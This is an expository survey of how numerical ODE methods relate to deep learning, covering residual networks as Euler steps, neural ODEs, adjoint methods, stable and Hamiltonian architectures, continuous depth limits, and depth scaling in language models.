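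The method takes a lot of computation because it needs the top eigenvectors at every update. Lowell and Kastner start each search from the previous eigenvectors, so one to three rounds are usually enough. For ten image classes, that still means 11 to 33 Hessian-vector products per update, each computed over the whole training set. The same rule would be impractical for a language model, which has tens of thousands of outputs.

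### Why ordinary optimisers remain standard

Higher-order solvers such as RK4 reduce discretisation error, which is often not the main obstacle in training. In mini-batch training, RK4 follows the flow of each mini-batch's loss more accurately than Euler's method does, but that flow differs from the full-batch flow. The resulting random deviation is proportional to √η for both methods, where η is the step size.

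In full-batch training, following gradient flow leads into very sharp regions. To follow it on the VGG network discussed earlier, RK4 would need a learning rate below about 0.00125 at the peak sharpness and would have to compute four gradients per step. Gradient descent can use a larger learning rate at the edge of stability. It leaves the flow's path there, but this doesn't matter for training as long as the loss falls and the final network works well.

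Momentum and preconditioning have been more useful for training than accurate solvers because they change the equation to one that allows faster progress per gradient evaluation. Accurate solvers remain useful in research as a reference for measuring how far an ordinary optimiser departs from gradient flow.

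## Residual layers as steps of Euler's method

A residual network can be read as Euler's method with depth in place of time. Training by gradient descent can also be read as Euler's method, but the two readings are independent. A network without residual layers can still be trained by gradient descent, and a residual network keeps its Euler-like form whatever optimiser trains it.

### From residual networks to neural ODEs

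Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry (2025) point out in *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* that the designers of residual networks wanted to make very deep networks trainable and did not have differential equations in mind. Weinan E proposed studying these networks as dynamical systems in 2017. Haber and Ruthotto (2017), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, used the stability theory of Euler's method to design new layers. In 2018 Yiping Lu and colleagues extended the idea to three other image networks, PolyNet, FractalNet and RevNet, matching their layers with more elaborate solvers. Queiruga, Erichson and colleagues (2020) review this work in *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks* but argue that a resemblance between formulas is not enough.

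Also in 2018, Ricky Chen and colleagues introduced the neural ODE, which starts from the equation instead of the layers:

dh/dt = f(h, t, w), for t from 0 to 1

The input sets h(0), the output is h(1), and f is a small neural network with parameters w. A numerical solver replaces the stack of layers, so the number of solver steps corresponds to depth. Ordinary layers can come before and after the solver, for example to turn h(1) into a class label.

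Neural ODEs have done well in physical modelling and in generating data, but they did not replace residual networks for classifying images. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, earlier neural ODEs had only matched ResNet-18, a small residual network, according to Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*

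### Two conditions beyond the form

Any residual layer h + F(h) is an Euler step for some equation, since F can always serve as the velocity. The comparison is informative only if the network approaches one particular equation as it gets deeper. For this to happen, Li and Shi (2017), in *A Flow Model of Neural Networks*, require that each layer's contribution be small compared with the hidden state and that neighbouring layers have similar parameters.

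With K layers, the natural size for a contribution is of order 1/K, so that the total stays finite:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (1/K) f(hₖ, wₖ)

This first condition is easy to impose. When Sander and colleagues added the factor 1/K to ResNet-101, its accuracy stayed at 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 77.8% to 77.9% on ImageNet. When they made layers share weights, very deep networks did badly without the factor but still worked with it.

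For the second condition, they choose a smooth function φ(h, t) that agrees with the layers, so that φ(h, k/K) = f(h, wₖ), and compare the network with the equation dh/dt = φ(h, t). Let Λ bound how fast φ changes with h, and let C be the largest acceleration that φ produces near the solution. Then

‖hₖ − h(k/K)‖ ≤ C(e^Λ − 1)/(2ΛK).

This bound has the form of the usual first-order error of Euler's method, but C can depend on K. Part of the acceleration comes from the change in φ between consecutive layers, which are only 1/K apart in time. If consecutive layers differ by an amount that does not depend on K, φ changes at a rate proportional to K. C then grows in proportion to K, and the bound does not shrink as the network gets deeper.

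Sander and colleagues give a small example in which a residual network and its differential equation produce different outputs, however many layers the network has. The network has K layers and starts from h = 0. Its weights alternate between 1 and −1, and f is the square of the weight, so each layer adds 1/K and the network outputs 1. Joining the weights with straight lines gives a continuous function of depth for the differential equation. Between layers, the weight moves linearly between 1 and −1 and its square averages 1/3, so the equation outputs 1/3.

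The answer depends on what one interpolates. Interpolating the layers' contributions instead of their weights gives a constant velocity of 1, which reproduces the network exactly. But this choice can also fail. If layer k has f = k, the network's output differs from the interpolated equation's by ½ at every depth K, because the contributions grow with K.

Training can preserve smoothness in depth if the network starts with it. Neighbouring layers with similar weights and inputs receive similar gradients, so they tend to stay similar. Sander and colleagues prove this for layers of the form f(h, w) = wh, where w is a matrix, trained by gradient flow. If neighbouring weights start within order 1/K of each other, they stay that close throughout training, and the network approaches a neural ODE with an error of order 1/K.

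The theorem also requires a small initial loss. For uncorrelated inputs with unit variance, the matrix that the whole network computes must start within about 0.04 of the best one, so training can improve it only slightly.

### Why solutions cannot cross

If the hidden state is a single number x and a residual layer adds −2x to it, the output is x + (−2x) = −x, so the layer flips the sign of its input.

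No one-dimensional differential equation can take 1 to −1 and −1 to 1 if its velocity changes at a bounded rate with x. The two solutions would have to meet at some moment in between. Only one solution passes through any point at a given time, so they could not separate again.

If K equal layers share the contribution, each adds −2x/K and the network multiplies x by (1 − 2/K)^K:

| Layers | Output for x = 1 |
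|---|---|
| 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.063 |
| 10 | 0.107 |
| 100 | 0.133 |
| Limit | e^(−2) ≈ 0.135 |

The limit is the solution of dx/dt = −2x at time 1. A single layer is an Euler step of size 1 for this equation, which is the stability threshold. The step takes x to −x, whereas the solution approaches zero without ever reaching it.

Depth alone does not prevent such jumps. A 100-layer network still flips the sign of its input x if one layer adds −2x and the others add nothing, though this violates both conditions. Sander and colleagues trained 300-layer networks to compute x²/2 and −x²/2. For positive x, the first function preserves the order of the inputs and the second reverses it. The hidden states followed smooth paths that did not cross in the network trained on the first function, but crossed in the network trained on the second.

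Adding a dimension removes the obstacle. The equation dx/dt = −πy, dy/dt = πx rotates the plane by half a turn in unit time, taking (x, 0) to (−x, 0) without collisions. The principal flow similarly passes through the complex numbers to follow gradient descent past zero. A comparable problem in two dimensions is separating a disc of one class from a surrounding ring of another. No flow in the plane can move the disc out of the ring, but a flow in three dimensions can lift it out.

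### Training without storing the hidden states

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, works from the last layer back to the first and uses the hidden state at every layer, so the forward pass has to store all these states. According to Sander and colleagues, computing the gradients for ResNet-152 with batches of 128 ImageNet images takes about 22 GiB of memory. The parameters take only 220 MiB.

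Neural ODEs can avoid this storage with the adjoint method. Let a(t) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at time t, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of f with respect to h. In the scaled residual network, backpropagation computes

aₖ = aₖ₊₁ + (1/K) Jₖᵀaₖ₊₁,

which is an Euler step, taken backwards in time, for the adjoint equation

da/dt = −Jᵀa.

The gradient with respect to the parameters is the integral of (∂f/∂w)ᵀa over time. Computing J requires h(t), but a solver can recover it by running the original equation backwards from h(1), alongside a(t). Memory use then no longer grows with the number of steps, though recomputing h(t) takes extra computation. Haber and Ruthotto note that the adjoint method comes from optimal control and is older than backpropagation, which is a special case of it.

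A residual network can use the same trick by subtracting each layer's contribution on the way back:

h̃ₖ = h̃ₖ₊₁ − (1/K) f(h̃ₖ₊₁, wₖ)

The recovery is only approximate, because the forward step computes f at hₖ and the backward step computes it at h̃ₖ₊₁. With f = −2x, each forward layer multiplies x by 1 − 2/K and each backward step multiplies it by 1 + 2/K. A full round trip therefore multiplies x by (1 − 4/K²)^K, which is about 0.84 for 23 layers, 0.96 for 100 and 0.996 for 1,000.

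Sander and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered states is of order 1/K if f and its derivatives have bounds that do not depend on depth. The resulting error in each layer's gradient is of order 1/K². As the gradient itself is of order 1/K, the relative error is of order 1/K. These results do not require neighbouring layers to be similar. If the layers follow Heun's method instead of Euler's, such similarity reduces the recovery error to order 1/K².

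The method failed when they trained ResNet-101 on ImageNet. They had used the approximate gradients only in a group of 23 residual layers. The recovered states were evidently not accurate enough at that depth.

To prepare a network for the adjoint method, Sander and colleagues first trained one whose layers shared weights within each group, then copied those weights into a deeper network and let each layer's weights change separately. Fine-tuning with the adjoint method raised ImageNet accuracy from 73.1% to 75.1% in a network with 100 residual layers per group. This was the best result they knew of for a network resembling a neural ODE, but below the 77.8% of an ordinary ResNet-101. In a simpler network on CIFAR-10, the method's approximate gradients gave a large test error at small depth and matched exact gradients at large depth.

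### Swapping the solver

If a trained model represents a differential equation, a more accurate solver than Euler's method should give nearly the same output. The sign-flipping layer fails this test, because replacing its single step with two half-steps changes the output for x = 1 from −1 to 0.

Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020), in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, applied the test to neural ODEs. They trained models with a fixed step size, using either Euler's method or RK4, and tested them with other step sizes. They also tested the Euler-trained models with the midpoint method and RK4. The tasks were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two artificial problems. In one artificial problem, a particle slides with friction over a landscape with three valleys, and the model has to predict where it will come to rest. The data for this task do come from a differential equation.

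On the particle task, a step of 1/256 produced smooth paths, and accuracy stayed the same when a finer solver replaced the original. With a step of 1/8, the paths crossed, and switching to a finer solver sharply reduced accuracy. Each of the four tasks had a critical step size below which switching to a finer solver no longer affected accuracy. RK4 allowed larger steps than Euler's method.

When models were trained and tested with the same solver, accuracy did not clearly depend on the step size. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model represents a differential equation. Ott and colleagues propose checking this during training. About every 50 updates, their method compares the model's accuracy on one batch with its accuracy under a finer solver, and shortens the step if the finer solver gives lower accuracy.

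A model can pass the test without finding the right equation. The true particle equation has a point of attraction in each valley, but the trained model only pushed the three classes into different regions. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because the final classifier is insensitive to small changes in h(1).

Queiruga and colleagues ran a related test that measured error more strictly, as the distance from a known solution. They recorded the angle and velocity of a swinging pendulum at regular intervals and trained a small network G to serve as the velocity function. One version predicted the next state from the current state x with an Euler step, x + ΔG(x), where Δ is the time between recordings. Others used the midpoint method or RK4.

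The Euler and RK4 models both fitted the recorded motion closely. Halving the step made the Euler-trained model much less accurate, while the models trained with the midpoint method and RK4 stayed accurate. The midpoint and RK4 models also worked in each other's solvers, but putting the Euler-trained G into either of these solvers raised the error by orders of magnitude.

A Taylor series explains the failure. If f is the true velocity and f′ its matrix of derivatives, the pendulum moves by Δf + ½Δ²f′f in one interval of length Δ, plus smaller terms. An Euler step moves it by ΔG, so fitting the data requires G ≈ f + ½Δf′f. The network therefore learns roughly the average velocity over the interval, which is right for that step size and wrong for any other. Training changes the equation so that Euler's steps fit the data, which is the reverse of backward error analysis, where the equation is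 changed to fit the steps.

The same researchers built image classifiers whose weights are functions of depth, so the same weights can be used by solvers with different numbers of steps. A model trained on CIFAR-10 with RK4 and 32 steps in each of three blocks reached 93.57% accuracy. It scored 93.55% when switched to Euler's method, and 92.28% with six steps of another fourth-order method. The six-step version processed the test set in 6 seconds, compared with 33 for the original. An ordinary residual network of the same size reached 93.84%, so making the weights functions of depth reduced accuracy only slightly.

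### Learned equations that depend on the solver

A higher-order solver does not always give the right equation. Lu and Tsai (2025), in *Artifacts of Numerical Integration in Learning Dynamical Systems*, analyse the simplest case, dz/dt = λz with a complex λ. The real part of λ is the growth rate, negative for a damped oscillation, and the imaginary part is the frequency. Suppose that the solver's step Δ equals the interval between observations. The true solution multiplies z by exp(λΔ) in each interval. A solver multiplies it by p(λΔ), where p depends on the method, so training on exact data finds a value λ̂ that satisfies

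p(λ̂Δ) = exp(λΔ).

For Euler's method, p(λ̂Δ) = 1 + λ̂Δ, which gives λ̂ = (exp(λΔ) − 1)/Δ. The table applies this formula, with a step of 0.1, to one of Lu and Tsai's examples, a damped oscillation with growth rate −1 and frequency 12.6.

| Solver used in training | Learned growth rate | Learned frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Euler | −7.2 | 8.6 |
| RK4 | −0.8 | 12.8 |
| Backward Euler | +6.6 | 10.5 |
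| Implicit midpoint | −1.5 | 14.5 |

All four models fit the data perfectly, but the equation learned with backward Euler describes a growing oscillation, while the observed one decays. Backward Euler adds damping of its own, so the solutions of the learned equation have to grow to compensate. Euler's method makes oscillations grow, so the equation learned with it has too much damping.

A smaller step brings the learned equation closer to the true one. At a step of 0.01, Euler's method gives a growth rate of −1.8. But the sign can still be wrong when the true damping is weak or absent. At small steps, third- and fourth-order Runge–Kutta methods slightly damp an undamped oscillation, so the learned equation has solutions that grow slightly. Lu and Tsai trained a neural network with RK4 on observations of a damped pendulum. The network fitted the observations well, but an accurate solution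 of the learned equation showed growing swings.

They recommend the implicit midpoint method, which uses the velocity halfway between the old and new states. With exact data from a linear equation, it always learns correctly whether an oscillation is damped. In the table, its estimates have the right sign, but RK4's are closer to the true values, so the recommendation matters most when the long-term behaviour must be right. An image classifier has no true equation to recover, and dependence on the solver matters only if someone wants to change the solver or apply a theorem about the learned equation.

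### Architectures built for stability

Numerical theory can also help design layers whose differential equation has a desired property. Haber and Ruthotto start with layers that compute h + Δσ(Wh + b), where Δ is now the step size in depth, W is a square matrix and σ is the activation. If W has eigenvalues with positive real parts, small differences between inputs can grow from layer to layer. If all the real parts are clearly negative, the differences shrink towards zero and the gradients vanish. Haber and Ruthotto therefore want real parts close to zero.

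One way to ensure this is to set W = A − Aᵀ, which has only imaginary eigenvalues and so produces rotations. Euler's method turns rotations into outward spirals, but subtracting a small multiple of the identity matrix from W offsets the growth. The argument also assumes that W changes slowly with depth, which is encouraged by penalising the squared differences between the weights of neighbouring layers.

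Hamiltonian networks borrow their structure from the equations of frictionless mechanics, which conserve energy. They split the hidden state into two halves, y and z, and update them in turn:

y′ = y + ΔBᵀσ(Bz + b)

z′ = z − ΔCᵀσ(Cy′ + c)

The second update uses the new value y′, as in the symplectic Euler method. Adding ΔCᵀσ(Cy′ + c) to z′ recovers z, and subtracting ΔBᵀσ(Bz + b) from y′ then recovers y. The recovery is exact apart from rounding error at any depth and step size, so these layers save memory without the adjoint method's approximation. *Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks* (2017) builds image classifiers from such blocks, with convolutions in place of general matrices.

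The structure also limits vanishing gradients. Ehrhardt and colleagues show that the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to any earlier hidden state has a norm of at least 1. A small change to the earlier state in the most sensitive direction therefore reaches the output without shrinking. Changes in other directions can still shrink, and the bound does not stop gradients from growing.

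Results about the continuous equation carry over only partly to residual networks. In *A unified framework for Hamiltonian deep neural networks*, Galimberti, Xu and Ferrari Trecate (2021) prove that gradients neither vanish nor explode in the continuous equation if the weights are the same at every depth. Their networks have different weights in each layer and use plain Euler steps, which need not preserve this property. They therefore rely on experiments for the networks.

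The extra structure of a Hamiltonian network may not help on easy tasks. Ehrhardt and colleagues trained three 12-layer networks to separate two interleaved spirals. The Hamiltonian network and an ordinary residual network both classified every test point correctly, while a network without residual connections scored 51%, barely better than guessing.

Restricted layers may reduce accuracy on harder tasks. In the available comparison, Queiruga and colleagues list a Hamiltonian network at 89.3% on CIFAR-10 and a standard residual network at 93.8%, but the standard network has 12 times as many parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the restriction.

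A different design guarantees that no layer moves two inputs further apart:

h′ = h − ΔAᵀσ(Ah + b), with σ the ReLU function

This layer is a gradient descent step on a convex function of h whose curvature is at most ‖A‖², where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. The guarantee holds if Δ ≤ 2/‖A‖², which is the stability limit for gradient descent with ‖A‖² in place of the sharpness. If the guarantee holds for every layer of a classifier, no change to the input smaller than half the margin (the gap between the two highest class scores) can alter the predicted class.

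Ehrhardt and colleagues maintain the guarantee by re-estimating ‖A‖ after every training update and taking more, shorter steps when it has grown. The layers also cannot amplify a small difference between two inputs, even when that difference separates two classes. Like all layers derived from an equation for h, they keep the same number of entries in the hidden state. A network that reduces an image to a short list of scores therefore needs other layers too, and those must satisfy the same restriction for the guarantee to cover the whole network.

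## Whether real deep networks approach a continuous limit

A residual network approaches a differential equation only if its layers' contributions shrink at the right rate as layers are added. Let the exponent α set that rate:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + K^(−α) F(hₖ, wₖ)

If the weights vary smoothly with depth, α = 1 leads to a neural ODE. But standard training starts with independent random weights in every layer, and adding layers never turns these into a smooth function of depth. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* (2026) notes that such a network cannot converge to a continuous-depth model of finite width. Any continuous limit must therefore involve averages over many random weights.

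### How the scaling factor changes the limit

A model whose hidden state is a single number shows the effect of α. The state starts at h₀ = 1, and layer k adds K^(−α)aₖhₖ, where aₖ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Because the signs are random, the contributions largely cancel.

With α = 1, the variance of the output is (1 + 1/K²)^K − 1, or about 1/K. The output of a 100-layer network therefore typically differs from its input by about 0.1, and in the limit the two are equal. With α = ½, the variance is (1 + 1/K)^K − 1, which approaches 1.72. The output stays random at any depth, and the limit is the stochastic equation dh = h dZ, where Z is Brownian motion. With α below ½, the variance grows without bound.

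An untrained network with α = 1 therefore barely changes its input. If training adds the same number c to every aₖ, however, the output approaches e^c, because the shared changes add up while the random parts cancel. With α = ½, adding only c/√K to each aₖ multiplies the output by about the same factor, so in a 100-layer network each weight moves a tenth as far as with α = 1.

Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, show why these small movements matter. Suppose that a layer contributes K^(−α)w₂w₁h, with two weights instead of one. To change the hidden state by order 1/K per layer, each weight has to move by order K^(α−1). The contribution then changes by

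K^(−α)(w₂Δw₁ + w₁Δw₂ + Δw₁Δw₂)h.

The first two terms in the bracket produce a change of order 1/K, and the product Δw₁Δw₂ produces one of order K^(α−2). The ratio of the second change to the first is K^(α−1), which is constant for α = 1 but shrinks as 1/√K for α = ½. Without the product term, the layer is linear in the changes to its weights and is called lazy. It can recombine the features that its random initial weights compute, but it barely learns new ones.

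### How trained weights scale with depth

The scaling factor can also be learned. In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021) trained networks of many depths with layers of the form h + δσ(Ah + b), where δ is a trainable number, and measured how the weights changed with K. (This is Alain-Sam Cohen, not the Cohen of the edge-of-stability papers.)

| Network | Data | Number of layers | Size of the trained weights | Pattern across layers |
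|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, tanh, one shared δ | Artificial task, MNIST | 3 to 10,321 (artificial task), 3 to 942 (MNIST) | δ falls as K^(−0.7), A as K^(−0.2) to K^(−0.3) | Smooth |
| Fully connected, ReLU, one δ per layer | Artificial task, MNIST | 3 to 10,321 (artificial task), 3 to 942 (MNIST) | Trend in \|δ\|A falls as K^(−0.8) to K^(−0.9) | Trend plus noise |
| Convolutional, ReLU | CIFAR-10 | 8 to 121 | Largest weights barely shrink | A few large layers |

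In the tanh networks, δA falls roughly as 1/K and neighbouring layers become more alike, so the hidden states approach the solution of an ordinary differential equation. A itself also shrinks, so the input to tanh approaches zero, where tanh z is almost equal to z. Cohen and colleagues prove that under this scaling the limiting equation is linear in h, unlike the usual neural ODE, so an infinitely deep network would compute only a linear function. Convergence is slow, since K^(−0.3) is still 0.25 at 100 layers and 0.06 at 10,000.

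In the ReLU networks, the running sum of the weights over the layers looks like a random walk around a trend. Keeping the trend and removing the noise raised the training loss about tenfold, so much of what the network had learned was in the noise. With a smooth activation, weights that scale this way lead to a stochastic differential equation. The paper leaves open whether a limit exists for ReLU.

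The convolutional networks fit neither description. As depth increased, their largest weights stayed about the same size and the sum of squares over all layers did not grow, which suggests that a few layers make most of the change to the hidden state. A layer whose contribution never shrinks produces a jump in the hidden state, which no continuous path can reproduce. These experiments covered a narrower range of depths than the others, and the networks had no batch normalisation. The follow-up paper, *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (2022), still allows three outcomes: an ordinary differential equation, a stochastic one, or neither.

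### Starting from smooth weights

The scaling factor and initial weights can be chosen so that a residual network still approaches a neural ODE after training. *Implicit Regularization of Deep Residual Networks towards Neural ODEs* (Marion, Wu and colleagues, 2023) considers networks with K layers, a scaling factor of 1/K, a smooth activation and the same initial weights in every layer. It proves that, under gradient flow with clipped (size-limited) gradients, the weight matrices of neighbouring layers differ by at most C/K at any time up to T, where C is a constant. As K grows, the trained network approaches a neural ODE.

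This extends Sander and colleagues' result, that similar neighbouring layers stay similar during training, to nonlinear layers. The constant C grows exponentially with T in the proof, but in an experiment on artificial data the differences between neighbouring layers grew much more slowly. A second theorem covers unlimited training time. The training loss falls exponentially to zero and the limiting neural ODE fits every example if the blocks are wide enough relative to the number of examples, the network is deep enough and the targets are small.

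Marion and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with initial weights that were either identical across layers or independent from layer to layer. GELU is a smooth approximation of ReLU.

| Activation | Initial weights | Test accuracy | Smooth across layers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identity) | Identical | 59.8% | Yes |
| None (identity) | Independent | 59.6% | No |
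| GELU | Identical | 79.9% | Yes |
| GELU | Independent | 85.7% | No |
| ReLU | Identical | 88.1% | No |
| ReLU | Independent | 88.4% | No |

Smoothness was judged by eye. With GELU, the smooth network was almost six points less accurate than the other network. With ReLU, training destroyed the smoothness even when the layers started out identical, and the paper proves this for a simple case.

The authors conclude from the rough weights that a network with independent initial weights does not discretise a neural ODE. For transformers, the design behind current language models, *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) shows that the hidden states converge to the solution of a single equation if the weights converge to a function of depth. If the weights do not converge in this way, the argument shows only that each network stays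 within order 1/K of an equation built from its own weights, and that equation can change with every added layer.

### Random layers as samples of an average equation

Rough weights can still produce a smooth path. The hidden state passes through many layers before it changes much, so it responds to their average. Chizat (2026), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, turns this observation into a theorem about training from independent random weights. Each layer averages the outputs of M units, such as neurons with their incoming and outgoing weights:

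hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (1/KM) Σⱼ φ(hₖ, zⱼₖ), for j = 1, …, M

Here zⱼₖ contains the parameters of unit j in layer k, and φ is the unit's output. The corresponding average equation is

dh/ds = E[φ(h, Z(s))],

where s = k/K is the relative depth and Z(s) is a random unit from the distribution at that depth. Individual weights may jump from one layer to the next, but their distribution changes gradually.

One way to solve this equation numerically is to take Euler steps of size 1/K and estimate the expectation at each step from M random units. An untrained residual network performs exactly this calculation. During training the units influence one another only through hidden states, which average over many units, so they remain almost independent. Chizat shows by induction over the training steps that each step adds an error of at most the same order as the numerical method's error.

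For blocks that are two-layer networks, the hidden states after a fixed number of gradient descent steps differ from the average equation's by at most order

1/K + √(D/(KM)).

The first term is the usual error of Euler's method, and the second is the sampling error. For K = 100 and M = D, the terms are 0.01 and 0.1 up to constants, so the sampling error dominates. Halving the sampling error requires four times as many layers, or blocks four times as wide.

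Mini-batch training typically deviates from gradient flow by an amount proportional to √(η/B), where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. In a residual network, 1/K corresponds to η and M to B, so depth averages out the noise of narrow blocks just as a small learning rate averages out the noise of small batches. With D fixed, the limit holds even with one unit per layer.

Chizat tested the formula by training 2,100 small tanh networks on ten examples, with up to 200 layers, up to 200 units per layer and hidden states of up to 100 numbers. The measured errors matched the formula well unless D/(KM) was large, in which case they could be much larger than the formula's values. The theorem requires M to be at least proportional to D, and it requires some quantities in the gradient to be clipped. Its constants depend on the number of training steps.

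The same analysis connects the scaling regimes. Suppose we multiply the initial contributions by a factor r, holding D fixed. If r grows with the size of the network but stays well below √(KM), the layers become lazy, though the limit is still an ordinary differential equation. The error is of order 1/r + 1/K + r/√(KM). Once r reaches √(KM), the noise no longer averages out and the untrained network follows a stochastic equation. This regime corresponds to the 1/√K scaling when the block width is fixed.

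### Letting the hidden state grow

Large models have long hidden states as well as many layers. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, let D grow along with K and M, which adds an error of order 1/√D:

1/K + √(D/(KM)) + 1/√D

Making the hidden state longer reduces the last term but increases the sampling error unless K or M grows too. The total number of parameters P is proportional to KMD, and the best choice of K, M and D for a given P gives an error bound of order P^(−1/6). Using 64 times as many parameters therefore only halves the bound.

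The network's output may be closer to the limit than its hidden states are, because the final layer averages over their D entries. Experiments and a heuristic argument support the conjecture that the sampling error in the output is only of order D/(KM). For K = 100 and M = D, this would be 0.01 instead of 0.1. If the conjecture holds, both widths grow as the square of the depth in the most efficient shape.

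Large language models have proportions that suit this theory. In Meta's Llama 3 family, M is three to four times D in the two-layer blocks, and D/(KM) falls as the models get larger. In the 126-layer model, √(D/(KM)) is about 0.05, up to constants. But the constants in the theorem grow faster than exponentially with the number of training steps and examples, so the bound is of little use for a full language-model training run.

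In November 2026, Chaintron, Chizat and Maass described the limit more simply in *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs*. They prove that it is ordinary gradient descent on an average equation whose initial weights are Gaussian. Earlier descriptions of such limits involved correlations across the whole history of training, which made it hard to see that the limiting system still descends a gradient. If the inputs and outputs have finite dimensions, the limiting hidden state needs only as many entries as the input and output have together.

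The new theorem also drops the requirement that M be at least proportional to D, leaving the condition that D be much smaller than KM, up to logarithmic factors. The authors had considered grouping layers to do this but expected the details to be difficult. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found the complete argument from one prompt. The theorem still covers only a fixed number of training steps and excludes scalings with a stochastic limit.

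### Transferring settings across depth

If training approaches a common limit as layers are added, the best learning rate for a shallow network should also suit a deep one. Dey and colleagues tested this on transformer language models. They started from μP, which keeps the best settings stable as width grows but doesn't adjust for depth. They then scaled each block's contribution by either 1/√K or 1/K and changed the optimiser's settings to match. They call the 1/K version CompleteP.

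In runs of 300 million tokens with depths from 2 to 128 layers, the best learning rate and the best size of the initial weights stayed the same only with CompleteP. It was also the only version in which deeper models consistently reached a lower loss without retuning. When each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, all versions were less sensitive to the learning rate, but CompleteP still had the lowest loss.

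The table gives the validation loss of models with about 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings (the matrices that convert tokens to and from vectors).

| Factor on each block | 32 layers | 179 layers |
|---|---|---|
| None (μP) | 2.302 | 2.386 |
| 1/√K | 2.326 | 2.417 |
| 1/K (CompleteP) | 2.286 | 2.330 |

CompleteP needed 11.8% less computation than μP to reach a given loss at 32 layers, and 34.4% less at 179. Dey and colleagues attribute the growing advantage to μP's settings, which become less suitable as depth increases. The gap therefore exists partly because the settings were not retuned at each depth, and it might be smaller if each model were tuned separately.

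These results are what one would expect if 1/K scaling leads to a useful limit, and they are evidence against the lazy regime. They do not show that the hidden states follow a differential equation, because the experiments measured the loss and the best settings, not how the hidden states change from layer to layer. Many properties of a network could stabilise with depth even if the hidden states do not follow one.

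### Hidden states in trained language models

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, looked at that path directly. They compare three accounts of what layers do:

- In compositional assembly, each layer builds a more abstract description from the previous one.
- In procedural assembly, the layers are small steps along a smooth path, as in a neural ODE.
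- In ensemble averaging, many layers make similar attempts at the same transformation, and their errors partly cancel.

Researchers ran Pythia, a family of openly available language models, on two million tokens of web text and measured the angle between the hidden states before and after each layer. In the version with 410 million parameters and 24 layers, the first and last layers turned the hidden state by almost 90°. For 99.6% of tokens, the layers in between each turned it by roughly the same angle, about 26°. The hidden states of the other 0.4%, mostly the first tokens of documents, stopped changing early.

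Across Pythia models of different depths, the average turn in the middle layers was roughly proportional to 1/K. All the middle layers made smaller changes in deeper models, whereas under compositional assembly the extra layers should add new kinds of processing and leave the early layers much as they were. Tests on the Qwen-2.5 and OPT model families gave broadly similar results, although the last few layers in OPT behaved differently from the rest.

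To distinguish the two remaining accounts, Liu and colleagues measured the angle between the changes made by neighbouring layers. Successive changes along a smooth path should point in nearly the same direction. In Pythia the angles were large, so the changes were only weakly correlated. They did not consider this result decisive without a reference case, and turned to the loss.

### The loss and the number of layers

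They fitted the formula

loss = A/D^a + B/K^b + C/N^c + L₀,

where N is the number of training tokens and L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid. The data came from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022. After removing the 40 points with the highest loss, they had 203 left. The fit gave a = 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, b = 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and c = 0.30 ± 0.01 for data, with an average error of 0.4%. The part of the loss due to limited depth is therefore roughly proportional to 1/K.

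The formula predicted held-out points equally well. Resampling the data 200 times gave a depth exponent of 1.01 ± 0.02, and counting only the K − 2 middle layers gave 1.1 ± 0.2. Both estimates support a value near 1, though the second has an error bar about ten times as large.

A larger difficulty is that depth and width grew together in the Chinchilla models, with K roughly proportional to D^0.67. The depth term K^(−1.2) is therefore roughly proportional to D^(−0.8), which is hard to tell apart from the width term's D^(−0.98). Models that varied depth at a fixed width would give a cleaner measurement. The formula also has no term for the interaction between depth and the amount of training.

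### The toy models

To find out which account predicts an exponent of 1, Liu and colleagues trained small residual networks (the students) with 6 to 48 layers to imitate a fixed teacher network with 128 layers. The hidden states had 32 entries. The teacher's hidden state follows a smooth path if all its layers are identical, and a path resembling a random walk if the layers have independent random weights.

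With an independent teacher, the students' loss fell roughly as 1/K. The proposed explanation is that each student layer approximates the whole transformation and contributes an error of order 1/K. If the errors are independent, K of them add up to order 1/√K. Near its minimum the loss is quadratic in this total error, so it falls as 1/K. The students also resembled Pythia in that their middle layers made equal turns proportional to 1/K, and neighbouring changes were almost perpendicular.

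With an identical-layer teacher, the exponent rose from about 1 early in training to about 3. Each Euler step has an error of order 1/K². If all K errors point the same way, they add up to order 1/K and the loss falls as 1/K². If they are independent, they add up to order K^(−3/2) and the loss falls as 1/K³. Independence is a surprising assumption, because local errors should change slowly from layer to layer on a smooth path. The measured exponent supports the 1/K³ prediction, but it is less certain that independent errors are the reason.

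The smooth teacher also produced an exponent near 1 when its output probabilities were sharply peaked. In that case the students' loss was still falling when training ended, and the paper attributes the low exponent to incomplete training. The paper rejects this explanation for language models because it aims to describe depth scaling after convergence. But language models also learn peaked distributions, and their training usually stops while the loss is still falling, so an exponent near 1 does not by itself rule out a smooth path.

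### Removing, reordering and comparing layers

Other studies also suggest that language models spread similar work over many layers. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lad and colleagues in which models tolerated the deletion or reordering of layers. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that layers in the second half of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models contributed much less than those in the first, and that skipping them had a much smaller effect on later computations and on the output. It found no evidence that the models used extra depth to combine intermediate results in multi-step reasoning questions.

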